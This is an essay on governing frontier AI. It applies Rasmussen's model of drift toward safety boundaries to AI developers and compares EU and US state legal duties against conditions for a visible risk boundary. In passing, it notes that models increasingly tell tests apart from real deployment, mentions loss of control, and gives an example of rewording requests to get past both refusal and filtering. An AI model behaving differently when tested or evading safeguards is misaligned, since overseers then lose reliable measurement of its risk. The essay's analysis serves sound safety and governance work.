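# Adding rules or making risk boundaries visible: two strategies for governing frontier AI

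## Rules, boundaries and margins in the governance of frontier AI

Frontier AI usually means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable systems in existence. A general-purpose system can write, program, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, while a narrow one does a single job, such as ranking search results. The UK government used nearly this wording for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and developers kept to it in their pledges at a second summit in Seoul the next year. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists other definitions, based on dangerous capabilities or on the computing power used in training, and finds no agreement among them. Defining frontier AI by relative capability helps in discussing risk because it leaves open whether a given frontier model is dangerous, so someone has to investigate that.

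The debate over governing frontier AI centres on a few severe harms. One is weapons uplift, meaning help that enables people to build a biological or chemical weapon they could not otherwise have built. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help to novices. A second is cyberattack. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal and state-associated groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The most disputed harm is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that AI systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such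 as autonomous operation. They define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm.

Developers make most of the important decisions about frontier AI, including how large a model to train, what to test it for and whether to release it. In Britain a state body, the AI Security Institute, tests leading systems before and after deployment, and its findings help companies strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The company still decides whether to deploy. Leading developers have also agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under the text reprinted in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, they promise in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. A few jurisdictions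 have begun to turn such practices into law. Even so, Bengio and colleagues could name no established way for anyone outside a company to validate, before release, its decision that a risk is acceptable.

### The driver and the cliff edge

A frontier AI developer can pass every required safety check and still not know at what point its system becomes dangerous. The checks can confirm that the required safeguards are in place without showing how close the system is to that point.

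A rule is a requirement to perform or avoid a specified act, and somebody can check whether it has been met without knowing how large the risk is. For example, a mechanic can certify that a car meets inspection rules without having seen the coastal road where it will be driven. On that road, the cliff edge is a boundary. In AI, the boundary of unacceptable risk is the point in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use beyond which the people responsible judge the risk too high to accept. The margin is the distance between present operation and that boundary, like the strip of tarmac between the car's wheels and the cliff edge.

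Suppose the driver makes the trip every day and is paid per delivery. Cutting one bend saves a few seconds, and when nothing goes wrong, the driver treats that line as the starting point the next day. The driver never breaks an inspection rule. This gradual movement toward the boundary, through many locally reasonable decisions made under pressure of cost, workload or competition, is called drift.

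The inspection is still useful, since a car with bad brakes needs a wider margin than a car with good ones. But the certificate doesn't show the margin, and drivers can use up the benefit of better equipment by driving harder. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) cites traffic studies in which drivers' adaptation offset the benefit of anti-lock brakes.

Two kinds of rule are common in AI governance. A documentation duty is a legal or contractual duty to write down, file or publish information about a system or its risk management, much as a lorry driver must keep a log book. A conformity procedure is a formal check that a product or management system meets listed requirements before it goes on the market, much like a vehicle inspection. Box-ticking means meeting the letter of either kind of rule without changing the risk it was aimed at.

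A cliff edge is easier to locate than a risk boundary in AI, because surveyors can find it and everyone will agree on where it is. The boundary for a frontier model depends partly on what the model can do and partly on how much harm a society, or a company, will accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a standard process in which an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies and analyses the risks, compares them with the criteria, and reduces them until they pass. The paper adds that most AI-specific risk management standards predate frontier AI and address narrow systems. A developer may therefore be unable to see the boundary because nobody has measured what the model can do, or because nobody has yet decided how much harm is acceptable.

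### Control through levels

Other people also influence how the driver drives, such as the employer who sets the delivery times and the legislators who wrote the traffic code. Rasmussen builds his account of safety around them. He treats safety as a matter of control, in which people must keep a hazardous process within bounds so that productive work does not cause harm as a side effect. Control runs through a series of levels, from government at the top to the process at the bottom, with instructions passing down and information about actual conditions passing back up. He wrote about ships, power stations and chemical plants, so the AI column below is an analogy.

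| Level in Rasmussen's scheme | Place in frontier AI | Passes down | Receives from below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Legislature and ministers | Laws | Safety reviews, accident analyses |
| Regulators and associations | AI regulator, standards bodies | Regulations | Incident reports |
| Company | Board and chief executive | Company policy | Operations reviews |
| Management | Heads of research and product | Plans | Logs and work reports |
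| Staff | Research team that trains and tests the model | Actions | Observations and data |
| Hazardous process | The model, in training and in use | | |

As rules pass down from legislators to engineers, people at each level interpret them and add local detail. A law that demands "adequate" risk management becomes a regulator's guidance, then a company policy, then a dated test plan, and finally part of an engineer's daily work. Each level also faces its own pressures, from public opinion at the top to market conditions and fast technical change further down. The levels respond at different speeds, and legislation is the slowest.

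How close one group is to the boundary depends on what other groups are doing. Suppose a research team shortens its testing because it counts on strict monitoring after release, while the product team cuts back the monitoring because it counts on thorough testing. Each team has a sensible reason, but neither can see that together they have used up the margin. A boundary can therefore be visible at one level and hidden at another, and any claim that it is visible needs to specify to whom.

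*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) already applies the scheme to AI. It uses Rasmussen's cross-level view to test the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, asking among other things whether responsibility and authority connect across levels. The analogy fits less well at the bottom of the table. A boiler does not behave differently when an inspector reads its gauge, whereas Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment. This affects the tests, reports and monitoring by which decision makers learn how close they are to the boundary. Rasmussen calls these the measuring channel and warns that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

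### Four conditions for a visible boundary

Rasmussen's remedy is to identify the boundaries of safe operation explicitly, make them visible to the people at work, and let those people learn to cope with them. He gives no test for when a boundary counts as visible, but he lists what to establish about every decision maker in the stack: their objectives, their information about the actual state of affairs, their competence, and their commitment to safety. The following conditions are a working definition of visibility drawn from that list, though not in his words.

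- Someone has stated a limit on risk.
- Someone measures the distance between the system and that limit.
- The result reaches the people who decide before they decide.
- Reaching the limit triggers a response.

Suppose a company says it will not release a model that gives a novice substantial help toward a known biological weapon unless further safeguards are in place. It runs an uplift study, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others with, for example, only the internet. The executives receive the results a week before they meet to decide whether to approve the release, and if the results are bad, they delay the release or add the safeguards. The boundary is visible to the executives when they make their decision. If the study took place a week after the release instead, they would decide without knowing the results, even if everything else stayed the same.

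The definition does not list competence separately, but implies it by requiring that the result reach the decision makers. Rasmussen asks whether the information is comparable with the objectives as the decision maker understands them. A benchmark score does not help a board that has no idea whether it is near the limit.

Requiring a response stretches the ordinary meaning of "visible", since a driver can see an edge and still go over it. The requirement belongs in the definition because a limit that triggers no response is hard to distinguish from a remark. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which looks for lessons for AI in past disasters, raises the same problem about checklists, asking what use they are if ignoring them has no consequences. A response may still be only a promise that a company has made to itself, and the definition does not settle whether the company will keep it when a rival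 is close behind.

Publishing a safety framework meets only part of this, though it can appear to meet all of it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that issued or revised one in 2025. A framework may state its limits as capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt, or as risk thresholds, which set a likelihood and severity of harm that the developer must not exceed. Publication supplies the stated limit and the promised response, but whether the measurement is made, and made in time, depends on what happens inside the company.

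### Three hard cases

A speed limit is both a rule and a boundary. It is a rule because a police officer with a radar gun can enforce it without knowing about the bend ahead. It also marks a boundary, because someone judged that driving any faster on that road was too dangerous. It meets the four conditions, since the limit is on the sign, the driver's speed is measured on the dashboard, the driver can read it before the bend, and the response is to brake or risk a fine. Its weakness is that the limit is the same whether the road is dry or icy. A fixed limit for an AI model can similarly become outdated, since developers now get much of their improvement after the initial training, by refining a model or letting it use more computing power for each answer.

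A duty to file a risk report is harder to classify as either adding a rule or making a boundary visible, because two developers can fulfil it with very different documents. One describes the company's committees, lists the tests it ran and affirms its commitment to safety. The other states the limit, gives the measured result, estimates the remaining margin, and goes to the board before the release as well as to the regulator. An official who checks only that a report has arrived will pass both. Rasmussen saw a use for such duties. He notes that where the law sets broad objectives and leaves the details to companies, governments have typically required companies to document how they meet the objectives and to disclose this to the agency, to local officials and to the people at risk. Documentation then forms part of the measuring channel. But a report that reaches only the regulator may inform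 the regulator about the margin without informing the research team.

A compute threshold is a set amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which specific rules apply. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and attaches further obligations. This boundary is easy for developers to see because they can estimate the figure before training begins and crossing it has a definite consequence. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that all of them rely on figures the developers report themselves.

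Compute thresholds, however, limit an input to the model as a proxy for risk, and researchers disagree about how good a proxy it is. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some defend the thresholds if governments implement them well, some reject them as poor proxies, and others would accept them only in combination with measures closer to risk. Critics can point to errors in both directions. Dangerous models may fall below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques for reaching frontier capability below it: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise treats initial training compute as a good example of a proxy going wrong, because later reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use have become relatively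 more important. A fixed threshold that once caught only the largest models will also come to catch many ordinary ones as training compute grows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months, which works out to a tenfold increase in about twenty months.

A compute threshold seems to work better as a way to select which developers must look for their risk boundary than as the boundary itself. *The Closing Window* (2026) states that a threshold can restrain dangerous AI only if advanced models need large, monitored computing clusters to train and models trainable below the threshold remain non-dangerous. A threshold used only for selection can tolerate more error, and it keeps the number of regulated models manageable. A compute threshold can meet every part of the working definition except the requirement that the stated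 limit be a limit on risk, so a developer just below it has learned nothing about its margin.

The two strategies overlap, so a legislator does not have to pick one. A rule can itself be a boundary, as the speed limit is. A rule can also supply a condition that a boundary lacks, for instance by requiring a company to show its board the test results before launch. Some rules are worth having even though they contain no information about risk. Requiring a company to encrypt a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, hinders thieves whether or not anyone knows the margin. Counting rules is therefore less useful than asking what each added rule shows the people who must obey it about how close they are to a boundary.

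## Rasmussen's argument against safety by rules

Rasmussen began his career designing technical defences of the kind that safety rules protect. He worked at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark on control and safety systems for hazardous plants, and in 1962 he and a colleague showed that engineers could make such systems extremely reliable by duplicating their parts, as long as staff met certain standards of repair. When his group compared its designs with accident records, though, many of the problems lay in how people and machines worked together. He went on to study operators, then the people who plan their work, then managers, and eventually the laws that try to influence managers. The argument of his 1997 paper runs roughly as follows:

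1. No instruction settles every choice in a job, so people at work have to settle the rest themselves.
2. They do so under pressure to save effort and money, which moves their work toward the boundary of safe operation.
3. Where several defences stand in the way of an accident, weakening one of them has no visible effect, so nobody corrects it.
4. Technology changes faster than anyone can rewrite the instructions.
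5. Therefore prescribing acts from above will not keep an organisation on the safe side of the boundary, and the people at work need to see where it is.

If the premises are true, they are a good reason to doubt that rules prescribing what people do are enough for safety. They are a weaker reason to think that making the boundary visible is enough, because people under the same pressure could see it and keep moving toward it.

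### Gaps that no instruction closes

An instruction usually sets the goal of a task and some of its steps, and leaves the worker to choose the means and the timing. Its writer cannot foresee every local circumstance and tends to think about one task at a time, while the worker has to fit together several at once. Rasmussen concludes that "rules, laws, and instructions practically speaking are never followed to the letter." He points out that civil servants can strike by working exactly to rule, which would have no effect if they normally followed every rule. Even in nuclear power stations, where procedures are unusually strict, researchers repeatedly found operators modifying their instructions, and these changes appeared quite rational given the workload and the time available.

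A rule requiring developers to test, before release, whether a model can help with biological weapons has similar gaps. It may not specify how many attempts testers must make, how hard they must try to elicit the model's capabilities, or whether they must retest if engineers change the model a few days before launch. Someone on the team has to decide these things, probably while working toward a release date.

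If everyone departs from the rules, investigators can nearly always find somebody who broke one. Rasmussen thinks this helps explain why accident reviews name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases. Peter Mascini studied the reasons that staff at a coke factory gave for breaking rules. Their answers made him doubt the common assumptions after a disaster that the rules are good and that those who break them are in the wrong. He adds that investigators who already know how badly things turned out have trouble judging this fairly.

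Hale and Borys, in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed the research on workplace safety rules since 1986 and found two views of them. In the classical view, rules are fixed limits imposed on operators from above, and a violation is bad behaviour to suppress. In the other, the operators are the experts, and much of their competence lies in adapting rules to situations that the rule-makers did not anticipate. Rasmussen is closer to the second view, but he makes an exception for work in which the technical system tightly controls what the operator can do, because a list of steps describes that work well enough.

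### Drift toward the boundary

People find their way through these open choices by trying things out. Rasmussen pictures them moving in a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Day-to-day variation makes their behaviour move about randomly, like the molecules of a gas. Managers also push steadily away from economic failure, and workers steadily look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move behaviour toward the boundary of safe operation, even if nobody involved wants less safety.

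The moving point in Rasmussen's diagram represents how people choose to work, although, as Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) observes, it looks like the state of the system. Applied to AI, the point would represent how a company trains, tests and releases its models, and it could move toward the boundary while any given model stayed the same. *Going Solid*, which uses the diagram to discuss patient safety, calls Rasmussen's model descriptive rather than normative. It predicts which way an organisation will tend to move but does not specify how close to the boundary the organisation ought to be.

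Rasmussen's evidence comes from court reports on major accidents, including the chemical disasters at Flixborough and Bhopal, the Chernobyl reactor accident and the 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* outside Zeebrugge, Belgium. He argues that the organisations involved had been migrating toward an accident for some time under pressure to cut costs, and that these accidents were not a coincidence of independent failures and errors.

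Rasmussen's diagram of the ferry disaster shows that many people contributed to it. The shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier, truck companies routinely sent overweight loads, and the managers in charge of passengers let too many aboard, so the ship lost stability. The operations managers moved the ship from its usual route to Zeebrugge, where the berth had a different design, and kept the crew under time pressure. The docking procedure changed, and the crew began taking unsafe shortcuts. An investigator can put all of this on one page afterwards, but the people making the decisions worked in separate departments and organisations, at different times, and none of them could see all of it.

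Rasmussen adds that if an extra safety measure had prevented the act that set off such an accident, another act would very likely have set it off later. This is a problem for the usual way of making rules. Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, describe how a serious accident in which no one broke a rule tends to produce a new rule, usually a detailed ban on the behaviour that led to the accident. The new rule lengthens the rule book and may well prevent that behaviour, but the pressure that led people to it remains.

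### Defences that decay unseen

Hazardous plants rely on defence in depth, which means placing several independent protections between an error and a disaster so that no single failure can cause one. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen explains that this policy also hides errors, and he compares it with driving through Paris at rush hour. Drivers there survive because they see every mistake immediately and can correct it. In a plant with many defences, a technician can disable one and the plant will run as before. Rasmussen calls a fault that stays in the system this way a latent error.

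A small calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose an AI developer puts three defences between malicious users and dangerous instructions. It trains the model to refuse, it runs a filter over the answers, and its staff review suspicious accounts in time to stop them. Each defence fails 1 time in 100, and the failures are independent. The chance that all three fail on the same attempt is

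1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

Then customers complain about false alarms, so the engineers loosen the filter until it misses half of what it should catch. A manager who is short of staff has the team review only every second account. The chance is now

1/100 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/400,

which is 2,500 times worse. The company's safety documentation still lists three defences, and correctly so, since all three exist. Nor will experience necessarily correct the mistake. After a hundred attempts at this new level, the developer still has about a 78% chance of having seen no harm at all.

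The assumption of independence probably also makes the developer's safeguards look more reliable than they are. A user who words a request so that the model does not refuse may get the answer past the filter with the same wording. Rasmussen makes the general point that defence in depth achieves a very low probability of failure only if the faults are causally independent.

He also argues that organisations would gain more by finding latent errors sooner than by making fewer of them. The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a fault appears in a defence on average 100 weeks after the last repair. If someone fixes it within a week, the defence is out of action about 1% of the time. If nobody notices it for another 100 weeks, the defence is out of action half the time. Slower detection alone can therefore produce the decay from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2 in the example.

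Managers may have indicators that look reassuring. In 1986, an American nuclear industry group proposed using a plant's availability, the share of time it is able to run, as an indirect index of safety, because poor availability is associated with defective equipment. Rasmussen answers that availability is necessary for safety but not sufficient. He also notes that separate safety programmes have no visible results when they succeed, so they are the first thing an organisation cuts when money is short.

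The figure of 1 in 1,000,000 is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Rasmussen complains that companies typically carry out a risk analysis to get a new plant accepted and then stop using it. He wants them to treat its assumptions as conditions that must stay true for the plant to operate safely, and to monitor them for as long as it runs. In the example, this would mean measuring the filter's miss rate every month and comparing it with the 1 in 100 assumed in the original analysis.

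### Instructions in a fast-changing industry

Rasmussen grants that prescriptive rules from above may work in a stable society, where planners can analyse each task in advance and the analysis stays valid. He objects to relying on them when conditions change fast, and he explains why in terms of control engineering. A heating timer that runs from six to eight every morning is an open-loop control because it follows its plan whatever the temperature, while a thermostat is a closed-loop control because it measures the temperature and responds. Like any open-loop control, an instruction written in advance copes only with disturbances that the planner predicted.

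Rasmussen reports that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate rules for hazards at work. At that pace, a regulator who started drafting rules when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would finish between 2028 and 2032. Some legislators work faster, and some rules go out of date slowly. Slow rulemaking is therefore a stronger argument against detailed test procedures, for example, than against a requirement to lock the server room.

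### How well the model has been tested

The best-known independent test of Rasmussen's framework used the case of Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in Ontario. In May 2000, *E. coli* bacteria contaminated the town's water supply. Seven people died and 2,300 fell ill. Researchers compared the framework's predictions with the 700-page report of the public inquiry and found that they agreed closely with the causes of the outbreak. Individual workers had followed unsafe practices, the local government and a provincial agency had supervised them poorly, and the province had cut budgets. Some of the pressures behind the outbreak had existed for twenty years, during which the people involved had largely lacked feedback on how those pressures were affecting safety.

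This is a success for the framework, since Rasmussen developed it from industrial plants and ships and it also fitted a municipal waterworks. But the researchers already knew that a disaster had happened when they looked for its causes. Most organisations face pressure on costs and have people who bend rules, so an investigator who looks for drift after almost any disaster will probably find some. A harder test would be to follow many organisations over time, including those that never have an accident, and check whether the ones that drifted furthest had accidents more often.

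Other researchers have turned the model into a computer simulation, which faithfully reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen describes in a variety of scenarios. This shows that drift follows if pressure and weak feedback work as he supposes, but a simulation cannot establish whether they work that way in a given company. Such simulations were also rather scarce when *Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems* surveyed them. A database search, which its authors did not consider comprehensive, found only seven simulation models for safety, including one of the 1992 explosion at the Westray mine in Nova Scotia.

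Drift seems well supported as an explanation of some major accidents. There is less support for the claim that organisations under competition normally drift, and almost none for any estimate of how fast they do.

### Wider margins, safety campaigns and visible boundaries

Rasmussen compares three ways of keeping people away from the boundary. One is to move normal operation further from it. He expects people to use up the extra margin, as drivers did with anti-lock brakes, and he cites a similar finding about separate bicycle paths. Once people are working near the boundary again, they may be less safe than before if the redesign has made loss of control more sudden or left less room to recover.

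Some psychologists explain such findings with risk homeostasis, the theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they perceive at a constant level. Rasmussen doubts that anything as abstract as "risk" guides them. He thinks people respond to changes they can feel in the work as they approach the limit, as a driver feels the tyres begin to slip. If he is right, a probability in a report will do little to change what people do, and a boundary must be made visible through something they notice while working.

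Rasmussen's argument against wider margins depends on people noticing the extra margin. Drivers can feel that their brakes have improved, but a company's managers may not know that a regulator has built a large buffer into a requirement. If they don't know, they can't deliberately use up the buffer, although pressure to cut costs may still reduce it.

Another remedy is to campaign for safety through training and motivation. Rasmussen accepts that campaigns work, and his diagram shows them counteracting the pressures to reduce cost and effort. But they work only while they last, so they can never stop. He also thinks that industries that are already fairly safe have gained most of what they can from campaigns.

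Rasmussen thinks the most promising remedy is to make the boundary visible and give people practice at coping near it. Managers cannot read the safety report every time they make a decision, so in the older paper he proposes computer systems that would alert them when a condition for safe operation no longer holds and display an index of the current level of safety. He also expects an economic benefit, because a company that can see its limits may operate closer to them instead of keeping a large and costly distance.

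A regulator should be wary of that benefit, because if a visible boundary encourages companies to operate closer to it, any error in locating it becomes more dangerous. A known boundary looks better than the alternative Rasmussen compares it with, an excessive margin that decays unpredictably, but he does not discuss badly estimated boundaries at this point. He also reports no trial comparing the three remedies. His ranking is an experienced engineer's judgement, and he words it cautiously, saying that visible boundaries "appear" the most promising.

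Rasmussen's own classification of hazards points to a further difficulty with practising near the boundary, because some accidents are too severe to learn from by trial and error. Small accidents, such as injuries on building sites, happen often enough that safety managers can count them to see whether safety is improving. After a rarer and larger accident, such as a hotel fire or a plane crash, designers study what happened and improve the next design. Society cannot wait for data on the rarest and worst accidents, such as reactor meltdowns, so engineers have to predict their course from models. Reactor operators train on simulators because they cannot learn from repeated real meltdowns. Fraud committed with AI resembles the frequent small accidents, but a weapon built with AI help or a loss of control over AI systems resembles a meltdown, and people would have to learn about that boundary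 from tests, models and exercises.

### Who can locate the boundary

The ferry disaster is a problem for Rasmussen as well as for people who write rules. The cargo manager has no fixed boundary to look at, because the safe load depends on how many passengers another department lets aboard. Rasmussen recognises this and responds by studying the whole chain of decision makers for one particular hazard, from legislators to operators. For this, he and a colleague developed the AcciMap, a chart that places everyone who contributed to an accident at their level of society and shows how their decisions interacted.

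Such a chart shows an analyst who needs information from whom, but it does not deliver that information on the day. The cargo manager would still need the current passenger numbers. The reply therefore works only where someone builds and maintains the channels shown in the chart.

Rasmussen also acknowledges the method's limits in 1997. Engineers had developed ways to specify the conditions for safe operation of tightly structured systems such as power stations and chemical plants, though mostly to get new installations approved. For less structured work, he writes, making the boundaries explicit at all levels "is still a research issue." The older paper expresses more doubt, even about plants. It describes identifying hazards as an art that depends heavily on the analyst's experience and creativity, especially where human activity is involved.

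A company that develops frontier AI looks more like the unstructured case. Its engineers keep retraining its AI models and connecting them to new tools, and its customers find uses that nobody planned. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) gives two reasons why Rasmussen's model is still hard to apply even to ordinary software. First, many useful signals are shares of a total, such as how a team divides its effort. When one share rises, another has to fall, so a standard monitor for unusual changes can flag a harmless trade-off as growing risk. Second, developers keep replacing parts of the software, so a monitor fitted to the old design may be out of date before the rare event it is meant to catch. Krasnovsky proposes a method for observing drift in such data, but the fact that researchers were still working on this almost thirty years after Rasmussen's paper suggests how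 hard the problem is.

### Objectives, documents and commitment

Rasmussen did not oppose regulation. He saw legislators moving from prescribing acts to setting objectives that companies must achieve by means of their own choosing, and he regarded this change as closed-loop control put into practice. His example is the "general duty clause" in American law, which obliges employers to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, without specifying measures such as guard rails or helmets. According to Rasmussen, the clause substantially strengthened the regulator's ability to protect workers, because the regulator could apply it to new hazards without waiting years for a new rule. Detailed rules are still necessary under such a law, but they are written by people inside the company who know the circumstances.

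Rasmussen also reports the public's worry that laws of this kind are too loose, are hard to enforce, and leave too much to companies. Governments typically responded by requiring documentation, which he treats as part of the measuring channel. His argument therefore counts only against documents that don't give the people who set the objective information about a company's actual performance, and citing him against paperwork in general misreads him.

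Hale and colleagues distinguish three kinds of safety rules. Goals set a result to achieve, such as a cap on how much mercury a factory may release in a year. Risk-management process rules specify how a company should arrive at safe behaviour, for instance by assessing the risks before starting a new task. Action rules specify the behaviour itself, such as wearing an approved hard hat on a construction site. In these terms, Rasmussen argues against governing mainly by action rules imposed from above.

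Hale and colleagues share many of his doubts in *Regulatory Overload* (2011), a working paper that the Mercatus Center at George Mason University commissioned amid proposals to repeal regulations and reduce their burden. The more a regulator relies on action rules, the more rules and exceptions it needs, and following a rule in the wrong circumstances can be dangerous. Companies may also stop feeling responsible for managing their own risks. Small firms facing detailed rules tend to wait for the inspector to visit, ask what to do, and do that. Because a paper commissioned in this context would be expected to focus on the faults of rules, the advantages it acknowledges are more persuasive.

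Action rules have considerable advantages. An inspector can see that a guard is on a machine without waiting for an injury, and the company knows at once that it has complied. People with less expertise can follow a simple action rule that suits the situation. In an emergency, nobody has time to work out what to do from a goal. Hale and colleagues also observe that somebody always has to turn a goal into specific behaviour. If the regulator does not, the company must, and if the company does not, the worker has to do it on the spot. They conclude that the question is who should write the action rules, and note that whoever does needs time, motivation, competence and authority.

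A rule book also preserves the lessons of earlier accidents, so newcomers can benefit from them without repeating the accidents. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins goes further. According to AMSJ's *Rules*, he thinks industry has moved too far toward risk management and workers need the simplicity of rules, though he wants a balance between the two.

Rasmussen offers a partial answer when he asks whether the people who must interpret a broad objective understand the hazards in their own workplace. He calls this question critical once a regulator has delegated the interpretation to them. If they do not understand the hazards, his argument for objectives is much weaker, and a plain instruction may well protect people better. A new AI company with no specialists in biological weapons is arguably in this position. In the second part of their review, Hale and Borys (2013) look for a way to keep rules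 but let them change. Drawing on both views of rules, they make monitoring and adaptation central to rule management, so that exceptions found at work can lead to changes in the rules.

The original argument still has a gap, because people who can see a boundary may not stay behind it. Rasmussen asks separately whether decision makers are aware of the limits of safe operation and whether they have their priorities right, for example whether managers will pay to maintain the defences. Making the boundary visible addresses only awareness. Under the heading of commitment, Rasmussen also asks whether regulation succeeds in controlling management's priorities, so he evidently expected regulators to still have work to do after everyone could see the boundary.

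## Which legal duties on AI developers mark a boundary

The main laws on frontier AI in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to write down their own limits on catastrophic risk and follow them. None of these laws sets how much catastrophic risk a developer may accept. Legislators have set limits themselves only for narrower harms, most recently for AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

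The EU's AI Act has applied in stages since February 2025 and covers many kinds of AI, from software that screens job applicants to frontier models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the Act. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply only to frontier developers. Six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026.

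The table compares the duties with the four conditions for a visible boundary. Each entry describes only what the duty requires, and a developer may do more.

| Duty | Stated limit on risk | Measured distance | Result before the decision | Response at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU conformity procedure for high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider decides what is acceptable | Tests against thresholds the provider chose | Yes, before sale | No sale until the system conforms |
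| EU ban on generators of non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material (since 2 December 2026) | Legislators set it, without a figure | No set test | Implied, since the ban applies at market entry | No sale, and fines |
| EU Code: risk tiers and acceptance criteria | Provider sets it | Yes | Yes | No going ahead until the risk is acceptable |
| EU Code: forecast of the next tier | Uses the provider's tiers | Yes, in time | Yes | Action if unacceptable risk is foreseeable soon |
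| EU Code: Model Report | Explains the provider's limit | Yes | Reaches the regulator at release or shortly after | Update when the justification fails |
| Published framework under SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Developer sets thresholds | Developer describes its method | Yes, in SB 53 | Whatever the developer promised |
| SB 53: transparency report | None | Summary of results | Reaches the public at release | None |
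| SB 53: summaries of risk from internal use | None | Summary of assessments | Every three months, or on another schedule | None |
| SB 53: incident reports | None | Only after an incident | No | None beyond reporting |
| SB 315: annual audit (from January 2028) | None | Checks compliance | Once a year | Fines if the developer broke the law |
| White House accord | None among the reported terms | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Unclear | Not legally enforceable |

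### Conformity procedures and frontier models

The AI Act's conformity procedures apply to products and uses. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants will have to show that the software meets the requirements for high-risk systems before putting it on the market. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed these requirements after delays to technical standards and national authorities, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed areas such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system on the market by the relevant date will come under the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

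These procedures mostly affect frontier developers indirectly. If a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on a frontier model, the procedure covers the tool and its effect on loan applicants. It does not require anyone to find out whether the same model could help someone build a weapon.

The procedure does involve limits within its scope. Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to test a high-risk system against thresholds defined beforehand and to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the provider chooses the thresholds and decides what risk is acceptable.

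Some organisations will also have to assess how high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights before using them. The Commission has drafted a template for this assessment and plans to turn it into an automated tool, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. This is a documentation duty, and it too concerns the use of a system, not the capabilities of the underlying model.

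A separate chapter of the Act, in force since 2 August 2025, covers frontier models. Its stricter duties apply to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models may pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years, and they ask the Commission to keep the duties limited to companies developing frontier models.

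Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not mention risk tiers or safety margins. Those come from the Code, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool. A company may decline to sign it and show compliance another way. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

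### Who sets the tiers

A company that signs the safety chapter must adopt a framework that describes and justifies how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must use tiers to do this for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Each tier corresponds to a level of risk, and the company must define it by what the model can do and make it measurable. The model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers.

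Suppose a company defines its first tier of cyber capability as finding flaws in small programs, and its second as breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help. It sells first-tier models to anyone and second-tier models only to customers it has vetted. When one of its models reaches the second tier, the company has to define a third. Without that requirement, it could have no further boundaries defined when its models became most dangerous.

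The company sets all these tiers itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but considers it critical that they choose it in advance so that they don't adjust it when deciding whether to deploy.

A company may revise its framework if it records how and why in a changelog and sends the new version within five business days to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also have approved a framework internally at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. The rules seem to let a company loosen a tier a month before a launch, although it would have to record the change and defend it.

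The Code also sets no limit on how likely a harm may be before the risk becomes unacceptable. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may express the estimate in numbers (a percentage and a sum in euros) or in a word such as "moderate". One signatory could tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a major attack and another a 1 in 100,000 chance, though both would have to justify their choice.

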